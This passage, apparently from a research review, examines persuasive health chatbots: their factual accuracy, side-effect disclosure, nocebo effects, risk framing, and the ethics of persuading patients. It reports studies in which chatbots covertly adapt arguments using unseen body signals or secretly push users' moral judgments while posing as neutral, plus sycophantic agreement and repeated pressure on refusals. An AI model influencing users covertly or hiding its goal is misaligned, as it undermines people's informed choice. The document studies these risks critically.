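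An instruction to persuade could make this problem better or worse. If a parent says the HPV vaccine causes infertility, a sycophantic chatbot may agree, while one instructed to encourage vaccination may correct the claim. But if the parent says the vaccine has no side effects, the persuasive chatbot may leave the mistake uncorrected, because correcting it could make the parent hesitate. The experiments on warmth and false claims can't show how often each would happen.

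### Persuading with retrieved facts

*Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes PersuaBot, an early attempt to make a persuasive LLM chatbot accurate. A model drafts a persuasive reply and labels the purpose of each part. The program then checks each part against a library of documents. If it finds no support for a part, it looks for a real fact that would serve the same purpose. In an appeal for Save the Children, for example, the model invented a girl named Maria whom the charity had helped. The program replaced her with two real sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen.

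The health version of PersuaBot discussed COVID-19, flu and another respiratory virus and encouraged healthier habits, using CDC web pages as its source. An LLM played the users, some receptive and some skeptical. The CDC pages supported 80% to 90% of claims by the underlying models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and 96% to 98% of PersuaBot's. Raters found PersuaBot and the underlying models about equally persuasive, so the extra accuracy didn't seem to make PersuaBot less convincing.

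Simpler retrieval sometimes made answers less accurate. With skeptical users, a Llama 3 chatbot that used an ordinary retrieval method had 76.7% of its claims supported, compared with 85.1% for Llama 3 alone. Furumai and colleagues think the chatbot had too few facts to make a persuasive case and added unfounded claims to make up for it. This fits the idea from the political experiments that models make more errors when they run short of reliable facts.

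The experiment shows that retrieval can reduce errors, but not whether persuasion caused them, because every version was designed to persuade. The users were simulated, so the experiment also didn't measure whether the health conversations changed anyone's mind.

#### Tests of newer models

Newer models may make far fewer errors when they try to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave a version of GPT-5.6 the information prompt from the UK political experiments. The model discussed 60 of the same policies with 1,500 people and made about two claims per message, almost three times the UK average. Of its 12,681 claims, 95.7% passed the same fact-checking method, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues reported 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o with this prompt.

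This suggests that a persuasive chatbot can now make many claims with few errors, even about politics. But the researchers had no neutral version for comparison, so the prompt could still have lowered accuracy.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports nine automated persuasion tests on 15 models. In the only test that included medical questions, a model argued for a wrong answer in a debate with two other models, and the results were too unstable to rank the models reliably. In another test, models encouraged a simulated person to eat less meat, but the test scored the person's intentions and not the accuracy of the arguments.

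Some newer models also often don't argue for falsehoods when told to. When Dementaviciute and colleagues told models to defend false factual claims, a version of GPT-5.6 corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused or avoided the task in 84%. A health chatbot that did the same when told to promote a treatment with weak evidence would look accurate partly because it had stopped persuading.

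### A direct test of persuasion in health

A direct test would use one model and vary both its instructions and the strength of the evidence.

| | Neutral prompt | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | "Answer the parent's questions about the HPV vaccine" | The same, plus "Get the child vaccinated" |
| Weak evidence | "Answer the 20-year-old's questions about the booster" | The same, plus "Get them to have the booster" |

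Within each row, the neutral and persuasive chatbots would face the same opening questions and the same objections. An LLM could play the users, so no real patient would receive bad advice. Adding smoking to the top row, and statins for low-risk people to the bottom row, would make the result less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one vaccine.

Fact-checkers who don't know which prompt the chatbot had would score false claims, overstatements and omissions. They would compare each stated benefit or risk with the best estimate of its size, and check each conversation against a list of facts the user should hear.

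Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, used a similar method to score omissions. They had LLMs make doctors' messages to 163 prostate cancer patients more empathetic. They then measured the share of the doctor's medical facts that remained after editing and the share of facts in the edited message that came from the doctor. The vaccine test would use the list of facts in place of the doctor's message.

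#### How many conversations it would take

Suppose 5% of the neutral chatbot's claims are inaccurate and the researchers want to detect a rise to 8%. The number of claims they need from each chatbot is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.05 and *p*₂ is 0.08. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives about 1,050 claims per chatbot.

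That assumes each claim is independent, but errors may cluster in certain conversations. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same conversation. With ten claims per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the study would need about 2,000 claims from each chatbot, or 200 conversations. With five claims per conversation, it would need about 300 conversations from each.

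A correlation of 0.1 is probably cautious. The confidence interval Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give for GPT-5.6's accuracy implies a lower correlation, though health conversations may differ.

A test with 200 conversations in each of the four cells, or 800 in total, would be enough to detect a rise of 3 percentage points in the error rate for either the HPV vaccine or the booster. Showing that persuasion raises the error rate more when the evidence is weak would take more conversations, because the researchers would have to compare two changes. If the error rate stayed at 5% for the HPV vaccine and rose from 5% to 8% for the booster, they would need about 360 conversations per cell, or roughly 1,400 in all.

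The starting error rate might also be well below 5%, since it was 0.4% in the larger US trial of an HPV chatbot. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 440 conversations per chatbot.

Omissions are harder to detect because each fact, such as fainting, is scored only as mentioned or not mentioned. If the neutral chatbot mentions fainting in half of its conversations, a test with 200 conversations per chatbot would reliably detect only drops of about 14 percentage points or more. Researchers could detect smaller drops by using more conversations or combining the scores for several facts.

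Researchers should also record how often each chatbot declines to persuade and how many claims it makes, since a chatbot that makes more claims will make more errors even at the same error rate. Only a trial with real patients could show whether the persuasive prompt raises uptake, and that trial could leave out any version that was inaccurate with simulated patients.

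## Experiments on disclosing side effects and uncertainty

A health chatbot can persuade people without making false claims by leaving out side effects and uncertainty. Most research on the effects of such omissions has used written messages and no AI. The results suggest that vague reassurance achieves little, although disclosing a real drawback can put people off. With medicines, telling patients about side effects can also cause some of those effects.

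### Vague reassurance and open disclosure

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read a vague, reassuring description of a vaccine, while others read a transparent one that disclosed either positive or negative features.

Disclosing the vaccines' negative features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Describing the vaccines vaguely didn't increase acceptance either, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Openness about neutral and positive facts raised support for the vaccines, according to *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, a summary from Aarhus University, where the researchers worked.

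A health department promoting the HPV vaccine therefore has little reason to be vague, since most of the facts are favorable. The booster for a healthy 20-year-old is a harder case. Telling him how little he stands to gain would probably make him less likely to accept it, but these results suggest that being vague about the benefit wouldn't persuade him.

Petersen calls the hesitancy caused by openness "reason-based", meaning authorities can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having. He also argues that trust will matter the next time people need a vaccine. That is plausible, but the experiments measured people's reactions to a description, not what they did in a later campaign.

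### Balanced and persuasive messages

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) started with a real persuasive message from the website of the UK's National Health Service. It encouraged people to get a COVID-19 vaccine, called the vaccines "safe and effective", and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were.

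The researchers wrote a balanced version that presented vaccination as a choice. They included the number of COVID-19 cases in each group of a typical trial, the frequency of common side effects and the range of effectiveness across vaccines. They also acknowledged that nobody knew how long protection would last, and corrected rumors about DNA and fertility.

In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated UK adults read one of the two versions. They rated the balanced message 5.39 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 5.28, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' intentions to get vaccinated didn't clearly differ either.

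Unlike the average participant, people who began with doubts about the vaccines found the balanced message and its producers more trustworthy than the persuasive one and its producers. They also felt less anger and mentally argued back less. The 14% with the most favorable views found the persuasive message slightly more trustworthy. Doubters are the people a vaccine chatbot most needs to reach, but trusting the balanced message more didn't clearly make them more willing to get vaccinated.

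The experiment was a mild test of disclosure. Both versions mentioned blood clots and described serious side effects as extremely rare, so the persuasive version didn't omit the most alarming fact. The balanced version was also almost twice as long, which may have affected how people read it.

A second experiment, with 1,034 people, used messages about building a nuclear power plant. Readers again rated the balanced message as more trustworthy on average (4.92 against 4.70), but those who read the persuasive message supported the plant more. So a message can be more persuasive even when people trust it less. Kerr and colleagues didn't measure support beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the persuasive message had raised it or the balanced one had lowered it.

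They also point out that a message could give all the balanced information and still openly recommend one option. They didn't test this combination, although a health department would probably want it from an honest vaccine chatbot. The chatbot could say, "We recommend the HPV vaccine for your daughter. Her arm may be sore, and some adolescents faint after the injection."

### Disclosing uncertainty

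Experiments on disclosing uncertainty have had mixed results. In a December 2020 experiment with 2,165 people, Stedtnitz and colleagues told some of them the confidence interval around the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Disclosing the interval didn't weaken belief in the figures or the intention to get vaccinated. The researchers then told people that the results had turned out worse than expected, though still within the interval. Those who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine.

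This is encouraging for chatbots that people use for months. If a smoker still has cravings in week three, they have less reason to distrust a chatbot that said cravings usually last "two to four weeks" (an invented range) than one that said "two weeks".

By contrast, Ratcliff (2024), in *Framing COVID-19 Vaccine Preprint Research as Uncertain*, found that people who read a hedged news report about vaccine research had less favorable attitudes and intentions than those who read an unhedged one. They also trusted the scientists and the reporting less. The effects depended partly on how much people liked being told about scientific uncertainty.

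The difference may come from how each message expressed uncertainty. Kerr and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that giving a numeric range usually doesn't reduce trust, while saying only that there is "some uncertainty" can. When a numeric range is available, a chatbot should probably give it.

Overstating uncertainty is also inaccurate. In 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, although a large body of research has found none. Robert Böhm and colleagues tested the new wording in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, reports in *Words matter* that 2,989 US adults read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less inclined to get recommended ones and trusted the CDC less, regardless of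 their politics. A chatbot that hedged about everything to seem honest could do similar damage.

More information won't help if people can't follow it. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of the 265 who said official communication had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, about 61% felt key information was missing, but about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand. These are people's own explanations, and someone who already distrusts vaccines may find fault with any message.

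### The nocebo effect and the SAMSON trial

A nocebo effect is a symptom caused by expecting it rather than by the treatment. Most people who start statins later stop, usually because of side effects. In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) tested how many of these symptoms the drug causes.

The SAMSON trial enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms and didn't intend to restart. Each received 12 bottles, one per month, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants used an app to rate their symptoms every day from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). They could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

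| Type of month | Average symptom score | Months in which people stopped the tablets early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 17.2% |
| Statin | 16.3 | 21.6% |

The differences between statin and placebo months could be due to chance. To express how much of the extra burden also appeared on placebo, the researchers calculated a "nocebo ratio":

(placebo score − no-tablet score) ÷ (statin score − no-tablet score) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

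About 90% of the extra symptoms people had on statins also appeared on placebo. The empty bottles make this calculation possible because they show how many symptoms people had when they took no pills.

The researchers had planned to calculate a ratio for each person, but some people scored almost the same with and without statins, and dividing by a difference near zero gave absurd results. On an independent statistician's advice, they pooled everyone's scores instead. The monthly averages don't depend on that change. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* compares SAMSON with a larger trial, StatinWISE, which randomized 200 patients with muscle symptoms. Their average scores were also close, at 1.68 out of 10 on statin and 1.85 on placebo.

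Six months after SAMSON ended, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. They had seen their own results and discussed them with a doctor and a nurse. There was no comparison group, so some might have restarted anyway, though none had planned to when they joined.

### The dilemma for an adherence chatbot

Suppose a man who has just been prescribed a statin asks a chatbot about side effects. A full list may lead him to notice ordinary aches, blame the tablets and stop taking them. If the chatbot says little, he may feel deceived when his legs hurt, or fail to recognize a rare symptom that needs urgent care.

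SAMSON doesn't show how often a list would have this effect. Its participants had already had bad experiences with statins, which probably shaped their expectations more than any leaflet. In Aarhus University's *COVID-19 vaccine side-effects*, the researcher Lene Vase explains that people who expect a bad experience are more likely to have one. But people may also expect side effects because they had them before, so a link between expectations and symptoms doesn't prove that the expectations caused them.

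The dilemma continues if the man starts the statin and later writes that his legs hurt, that the pain eased within three days of stopping, and that the statin must be to blame. A sycophantic chatbot would agree. But in SAMSON, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days 50% of the times people stopped a statin and 60% of the times they stopped a placebo, so quick relief doesn't show that the statin caused the pain.

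A chatbot designed to keep him on the drug could make the opposite mistake and tell him the pain is only a nocebo effect. The trial's average across 60 people can't show whether that is true for him, and the trial excluded people who had had dangerous side effects such as rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle. An accurate reply would tell him that the pain is real, that its timing can't show whether the statin caused it, and that he should talk to his doctor before stopping the drug.

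### Positive framing

One proposed answer is to state the same risk more reassuringly, such as "90% of people have no muscle pain" instead of "10% have muscle pain". *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of 244 people, the framing of a side effect's likelihood changed how strongly they expected it. Lower expectations should lead to fewer nocebo symptoms, but an experiment has to measure the symptoms too to confirm this.

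Framing can also affect whether people accept a treatment. In *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 8,998 people in the US and UK. Adding the label "very low risk" next to the numerical risk of a side effect raised the share who would take a hypothetical vaccine by 3 percentage points. Comparing the risk with deaths in car accidents raised it by 2.4 points, and doing both raised it by 6.1, according to Patient Care Online (2022).

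Comparing the side effect with deaths from COVID-19 made almost no difference, even though that comparison is more relevant to the decision. A comparison with car accidents shows how small a risk is, but it doesn't help people weigh getting vaccinated against staying unvaccinated. A chatbot trained to pick the most persuasive true comparison might well pick the less useful one.

Positive framing can also reveal which side the speaker is on. The Communication Initiative, which summarizes research on health communication, describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a speaker was for or against vaccination based on statements such as that 999 of every 1,000 vaccinated people have no severe side effects. Participants took some of the statements as strongly in favor. A parent who has doubts about vaccines might notice the same slant in a chatbot's replies.

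### Absolute numbers and a comparison group

The format of the numbers also matters when a chatbot describes benefits. Suppose a drug cuts the five-year risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%. The relative reduction is 25% (1 ÷ 4), and the absolute reduction is 1 percentage point. The number needed to treat is 100 (1 ÷ 0.01), meaning that 100 people would have to take the drug for five years for one of them to avoid a heart attack.

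*How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects* reports a pilot trial that randomly assigned 770 people to one of six such formats and asked whether they would start taking statins. The middle column below shows each format using figures from the example above, not from the trial.

| Format | The same benefit, from 4% to 3% | Would start statins in the trial |
|---|---|---|
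| Relative reduction | 25% lower risk | 86% |
| Absolute reduction | 1 percentage point lower risk | 63% |
| Number needed to treat | 100 people treated for one to benefit | 63% |
| Event rates | 3% with the drug, 4% without | 60% |
| Tablets needed | About 182,500 tablets to prevent one heart attack | 69% |
| Whole numbers | 3 in 100 people with the drug, 4 in 100 without | 61% |

The relative reduction persuaded 25 percentage points more people than whole numbers did (rough interval 15 to 35). Earlier systematic reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* also found that relative reductions make a treatment look more effective and make people more likely to choose it. In those reviews, people judged the effect more accurately when they saw the percentages with and without treatment.

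All six descriptions are true, so each would pass a fact check. Choosing "25% lower risk" could make a chatbot more persuasive without lowering its accuracy score. The gain could be far larger than the political models got from most changes to their prompts, though the scales differ, so the comparison is loose. The chatbot could mislead further by mixing formats, for example by giving the benefit as "25%" but describing a side effect that rises from 1% to 2% as "one extra person in a hundred".

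Relative figures also hide how little a low-risk patient gains. Root and Smeeth (2017) calculate in *NNTs and NNHs* that if a statin lowers risk by 20%, doctors have to treat 25 people with a ten-year risk of 20% to prevent one event, but 500 people with a ten-year risk of 1%. A chatbot that doesn't know the user's risk can't say how much the drug would help.

It helps to compare side effects on a drug with those on a placebo. A chatbot could tell the man with the new prescription that people in the SAMSON trial stopped their pills early in about 22 of every 100 months on statins and about 17 of every 100 months on placebo. This would disclose the problem while showing him that the drug may not be the cause. The chatbot could also explain that everyone in the trial had previously quit statins, so his risk of side effects is probably lower. Nobody seems to have tested whether presenting the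 risk this way prevents nocebo symptoms.

A fact box is a small table that compares benefits and harms for people who did and didn't get a treatment. The Communication Initiative describes two experiments with fact boxes about a vaccine for an invented disease. When the box left out the benefits, people judged the vaccine about as risky as one that barely worked, and they were less willing to get it than one that was perfectly effective. Listing only side effects can therefore discourage people from getting a vaccine that would help them.

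### Asking patients how much they want to know

A chatbot could also ask, "Would you like to hear about all the side effects, or only the ones that need a doctor?" Patients who wanted less detail would then have fewer symptoms to expect, and the chatbot wouldn't have hidden the list from them. Ratcliff found that reactions to hedging varied with people's taste for such information, which suggests that one level of detail won't suit everyone. But no trial seems to have tested whether asking patients reduces nocebo symptoms or keeps them on their medicine.

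Patients also don't always prefer the format that informs them best. In the pilot trial of statin formats, 51% of participants preferred the relative reduction, the format that made people most likely to choose the drug, while only 25% preferred whole numbers. A chatbot that let users pick the format would often give them the figure that makes the drug look best.

### Single messages and conversations

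Most of these experiments gave people one message to read, with no chance to reply. A chatbot can mention muscle pain and, if the patient seems worried, follow up with the placebo figures, so disclosure might put off fewer people than it does in a leaflet. Most users of the Chinese HPV chatbot asked about safety or side effects, so vaccine chatbots should be designed to answer these questions.

Side effects are also easier to leave out in conversation. A leaflet gives every reader the same list, while a chatbot can answer only the question asked. A man who asks whether statins damage the liver could get a true answer without learning that they can also cause muscle pain.

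Researchers could randomly assign new statin patients to a chatbot that gives the full list of side effects, one that adds the rates on placebo, or one that asks how much they want to know. They would then track symptoms and refills for a year. If they counted only refills, a version that left patients uninformed might look best, so they should also test what patients know about the side effects.

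## Ethics of persuading patients and the public

Telling patients that a statin lowers their risk by 25% persuades more of them to take it than telling them it lowers their risk from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100, though both statements can be true. Ethicists disagree about whether a health service may choose the first wording because it persuades more people. Nearly all accept giving people reasons, and few accept threats. They disagree mostly about methods in between, such as framing, emotional appeals and leaving out information.

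### Five replies to one question

Suppose the parent of a 12-year-old girl asks the health department's chatbot what to watch for after the HPV vaccine.

| Kind of influence | Reply |
|---|---|
| Informing | "Her arm may be sore, and some adolescents faint after the injection. The vaccine protects against the virus that causes most cervical cancers." |
| Rational persuasion | The same, plus "We recommend it, because preventing cancer is worth a sore arm." |
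| Nudging | The same facts, plus "I've reserved Thursday at 4 for her. Reply CANCEL if you don't want it." |
| Manipulation | "Millions of girls have had it. You'd never forgive yourself if she got cancer." |
| Coercion | "Book by Friday or we'll report you to child protection." |

The standard categories of influence in bioethics come from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, with Nancy King. Rational persuasion works through reasons, coercion works through threats that a person can't resist, and manipulation is everything in between. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that this makes manipulation far too broad, since it would include a professor's offer of extra credit for attending a lecture. She divides the middle ground into influence that bypasses reasoning, such as default appointments and framing, and influence that works against it, such as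 guilt and social pressure, with a separate category for omission.

She also argues that whether an influence is wrong depends less on its category than on whether it makes other options harder to choose, whether people know it is happening and how it works, and whether they would mind if they knew. The relationship matters too, since shoppers expect a store to display its expensive goods prominently, while patients expect their doctor to be open with them.

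By these tests, the reserved appointment is fairly harmless, because the parent can see it and cancel it with one word. The manipulative reply hides the risk of fainting, so the parent has no chance to object. The reply's appeal to guilt is more disputed. *Beneficent Persuasion* (Swindell, McGuire and Halpern, 2010) advises doctors to have patients imagine the regret they would feel if they skipped a screening and a cancer went undetected.

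Brown (2025), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, distinguishes informing from persuading differently. Persuaders select facts to produce a particular decision, while informers select the facts the listener would consider relevant. Informers can still make recommendations. On this view, the second reply in the table could count as informing, because it recommends the vaccine without hiding anything.

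### Informed consent

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a 1986 book chapter, Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent. In the first, a patient intentionally authorizes a treatment, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. In the second, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules.

A person can authorize a procedure without meeting the formal rules for consent. In the chapter's example, a 19-year-old decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where people can't consent to surgery until they are 21. She has authorized the operation, but her consent isn't legally effective. A chatbot could cause the opposite problem. A parent who taps "I consent" after reading a slanted answer may satisfy the clinic's rules without understanding the decision.

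Accurate answers don't guarantee understanding either. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) cites a study in which LLMs working alone identified medical conditions with 94.9% accuracy, but members of the public using the same models named a correct condition less than 34.5% of the time. Checking a chatbot's claims therefore can't establish that its users are giving informed consent.

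Informed consent is also different from shared decision-making, in which patients and clinicians decide together which option best serves the patient's values. Faden and Beauchamp say consent doesn't depend on who proposed the treatment, as long as the patient authorizes it autonomously. A chatbot's recommendation therefore doesn't invalidate consent, although a misleading reason for the recommendation might.

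Brown points out that doctors have a legal reason to disclose risks, since treating someone without informed consent can count as battery. A campaign to get people to eat more fruit involves no physical contact, so the people running it have no comparable duty. A vaccine chatbot falls between the two because it doesn't touch the child, but its answers may settle the parent's decision before a nurse asks for consent.

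### The case for persuasion

Shaw and Elger (2013), in *Evidence-Based Persuasion*, call persuasion an essential part of medicine. They argue that doctors must always remove a patient's biases and may usually use evidence to recommend an option. They consider creating new biases normally wrong, but acceptable in rare cases. If a parent were deciding whether to vaccinate a daughter against HPV, a chatbot would remove a bias by correcting the belief that the vaccine causes infertility, and create one by exaggerating the daughter's risk of cancer.

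The case for persuasion starts from the premise that people often choose badly by their own standards. Swindell and colleagues describe a parent who refuses a vaccine after seeing a news report about a child who developed autism after vaccination. The parent gives the story too much weight because it is vivid. But a choice that looks biased may reflect the patient's values, as when someone turns down a drug because they hate taking pills. In *The role of persuasion*, a reply to critics, Shaw and Elger agree that the goal is an informed decision that fits the patient's values. That answers the objection only if the persuader asks about those values, and a persuader instructed to "get the child vaccinated" doesn't have to ask.

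Defenders of persuasion also argue that nobody can present options neutrally. A doctor has to mention either lumpectomy or mastectomy first, and the order may sway the patient, so they argue that the influence might as well be helpful. Critics can accept this and still object to avoidable influence. A chatbot has to mention something first, but it doesn't have to list the benefits, then the side effects and then the benefits again, which is one of the techniques Swindell and colleagues suggest. Defenders could reply that a perfectly balanced answer may be too long to follow, but even a short answer can include the main drawback.

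A more contested premise is that a good goal justifies choosing whichever true description works best. Swindell and colleagues would describe a mammogram's benefit in relative terms to women who should have one, but use absolute terms with healthy patients who want an unnecessary full-body scan. The obvious objection is that the doctor chooses the format to get the desired answer. Swindell, who later published as Blumenthal-Barby, came to criticize this kind of framing. Her 2012 article describes a doctor who uses relative risks to get a high-risk patient to take tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. She argues that this doctor isn't helping the patient weigh the options by the patient's own values.

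In the same article, she replies that a patient might approve of a doctor who mentions survival rates rather than death rates because the doctor knows this patient overestimates risks. But that justification depends on knowing the patient, so a health department that writes one prompt for thousands of strangers can't use it.

Public health officials can also argue that persuasion prevents harm to others. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, consider persuasion easier to justify when a behavior affects other people, when the risk is greater and when the evidence is more certain. Critics can respond that harm to others is a reason to tell people about that harm, but doesn't justify misleading them about their own risks.

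A vaccination law is public, so people can challenge it in court or vote against the politicians who passed it, but they can't challenge an omission they don't know about. This difference counts against an argument defenders might make, that milder pressure should be easier to justify because governments may sometimes require vaccination.

### The case for informing without steering

Over the 20th century, informed consent replaced the assumption that "doctor knows best", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011). Like informed consent, the case for informing patients without steering them relies on the idea that patients are the best judges of what matters to them. Swindell and colleagues accept this idea but deny that being the best judges of their goals makes people good at choosing what serves those goals. They say that leaving patients to decide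 alone "merely pays lip service" to autonomy.

Clinicians can explain a bias to patients instead of using it to persuade them. Swindell and colleagues themselves recommend this when the best choice is unclear. They describe a dialysis patient who has recently lost a leg and a partner and wants to stop treatment. The doctor should explain that people tend to overestimate how long they will feel miserable after a loss, and then leave the decision to the patient.

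Brown adds that when a doctor praises a treatment at length and mentions no downsides, the patient reasonably concludes that there are none worth mentioning. Brown calls persuasion "sneaky" when it looks like balanced information, and argues that it exploits the cooperation that communication depends on. Brown accepts that the slant could be less wrong if people expect a health department to promote vaccines, just as they expect a used-car salesman to praise the car. But some people do expect balance, and misleading them is worse than being unexpectedly candid with everyone else.

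Another argument for informing people is that it helps keep their trust over time. A health authority that plays down uncertainty about side effects may raise uptake now and lose trust later if the side effects turn out to be real. But candor can also reduce uptake, as it did when researchers disclosed the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines. Oxman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that candid information could widen inequalities if some people can't find or understand it. They suggest giving everyone a clear recommendation and making the reasons available to anyone who wants them.

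Patients disagree about whether doctors may persuade them. *Ethical considerations if doctors persuade patients* reports the views of 20 older women in the Baltimore area on doctors persuading patients to stop having mammograms or to move out of their homes after several falls. Some approved because of the possible health benefits, while others objected regardless of the benefits.

### Why the answer depends on the behavior

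Rossi and Yudell (2012) conclude in *The use of persuasion in public health communication* that persuasion is a problem in some circumstances but not in itself. Vaccination, smoking and statins show how much the circumstances matter.

Vaccination often protects other people, but how much depends on the vaccine. A girl who gets the HPV vaccine is less likely to infect a future partner. Tetanus doesn't spread from person to person, so a chatbot can't argue that the tetanus vaccine protects others. Parents are also choosing for a child, who will live with the consequences, and this strengthens the case both for a firm recommendation and for telling the parents everything they need to know.

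Most smokers want to quit, so a chatbot that encourages them to quit is usually helping with their own goal. Blumenthal-Barby thinks most people would accept vivid warning pictures on cigarette packs, partly because they counter tobacco advertising. But an argument for a welcome goal can still mislead. Brown imagines a campaign that lists what else the health service could buy with the money it spends on smokers, such as better school meals. Readers might wrongly believe that the savings would go to school meals.

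A patient at low risk who doesn't want to take a daily pill may reasonably refuse a statin, because the likely benefit is small. Swindell and colleagues say that doctors shouldn't try to persuade patients when a treatment's effectiveness is uncertain or when the decision requires balancing different values. Oxman and colleagues give breast cancer screening as an example, because for some women it isn't clear that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

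Motivational interviewing makes a similar distinction. A counselor helping someone quit smoking openly guides the person toward quitting, and pays more attention to their reasons for quitting than to their reasons for smoking. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed the method, advise counselors to stay neutral and explore the reasons on both sides equally when the right choice depends on the person's values, as with donating a kidney.

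A chatbot's style of questioning can therefore be appropriate for one topic and wrong for another. Asking a low-risk patient "What would you gain by taking a statin?" steers them toward the drug unless the chatbot also asks what they would dislike about taking it.

### What changes when the speaker is an AI

If a chatbot's library is wrong about a side effect, the error can reach every parent who asks about it, while a doctor who makes the same error misleads only their own patients. A doctor can also lose their license, which gives patients some protection that a chatbot can't offer.

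Responsibility for a chatbot's errors can be hard to assign. Mourão and Juliasse describe a patient who is harmed after following a chatbot's advice. The clinician didn't write the advice, the institution had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. They want each institution to name who is responsible for each foreseeable failure before anyone uses the chatbot.

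Doctors rarely press a competent adult to reconsider an informed refusal, but a chatbot doesn't get tired and could ask again every day. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, warn that this could wear patients down, and say that repeated prompting after a decision would probably amount to coercion. Under the 1986 definition it would be closer to manipulation, since the chatbot makes no threat. A reminder every four days helps a parent who keeps forgetting to book, but it pressures one who has already refused.

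Users may also not know the chatbot's goal. In the experiment behind *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", but also to push the user's rating of an immoral act up or down without telling the user which. A health department could hide its chatbot's goal just as easily. *Augmenting research consent* raises the possibility that a drug company could program a chatbot to pressure people into joining a trial.

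The strongest argument for chatbots is that a deployer can log every conversation, check a sample and correct an error for all future users at once. Clinics rarely record what doctors tell patients. Even in medical research, ethics boards review the written information for participants but not researchers' conversations with them, according to *Augmenting research consent*. Allen and colleagues add that an LLM can give more consistent information than many different staff would. But these advantages depend on someone reading the logs, because otherwise a chatbot can repeat an error for months.

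### Adapting to users' bodies without telling them

A chatbot can also tailor its arguments to information that users don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions, on subjects such as education and the cost of living. In two of these, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

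Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all four conversations, participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

After the researchers disclosed the sensing, ratings fell and the gap between the two versions shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disclosure had no clear effect on how far opinions moved. This suggests that people can become more critical of a chatbot without becoming harder to influence, but the evidence is weak. The study was small, and disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings.

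The measurements may not fully explain the adaptive version's persuasiveness either. It also had extra instructions and asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92% for the ordinary version. It may have persuaded people by sounding more assertive, and the researchers didn't test whether it identified people's emotions correctly.

The study is still a useful test of what disclosure should achieve. Blumenthal-Barby asks whether people know both that someone is influencing them and how. After disclosure, participants knew about the sensing but couldn't see how it shaped a particular reply. One said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

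A single notice at the start therefore isn't enough. Wei and colleagues recommend a constant sign that the chatbot is using body signals, a way to turn this off without losing the service, and a log of the signals and instructions the model received. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* lists other things clinicians should explain, including what the LLM does and how much a human reviews its work. A persuasive chatbot should also state its goal, such as "The health department wants more children to get this vaccine."

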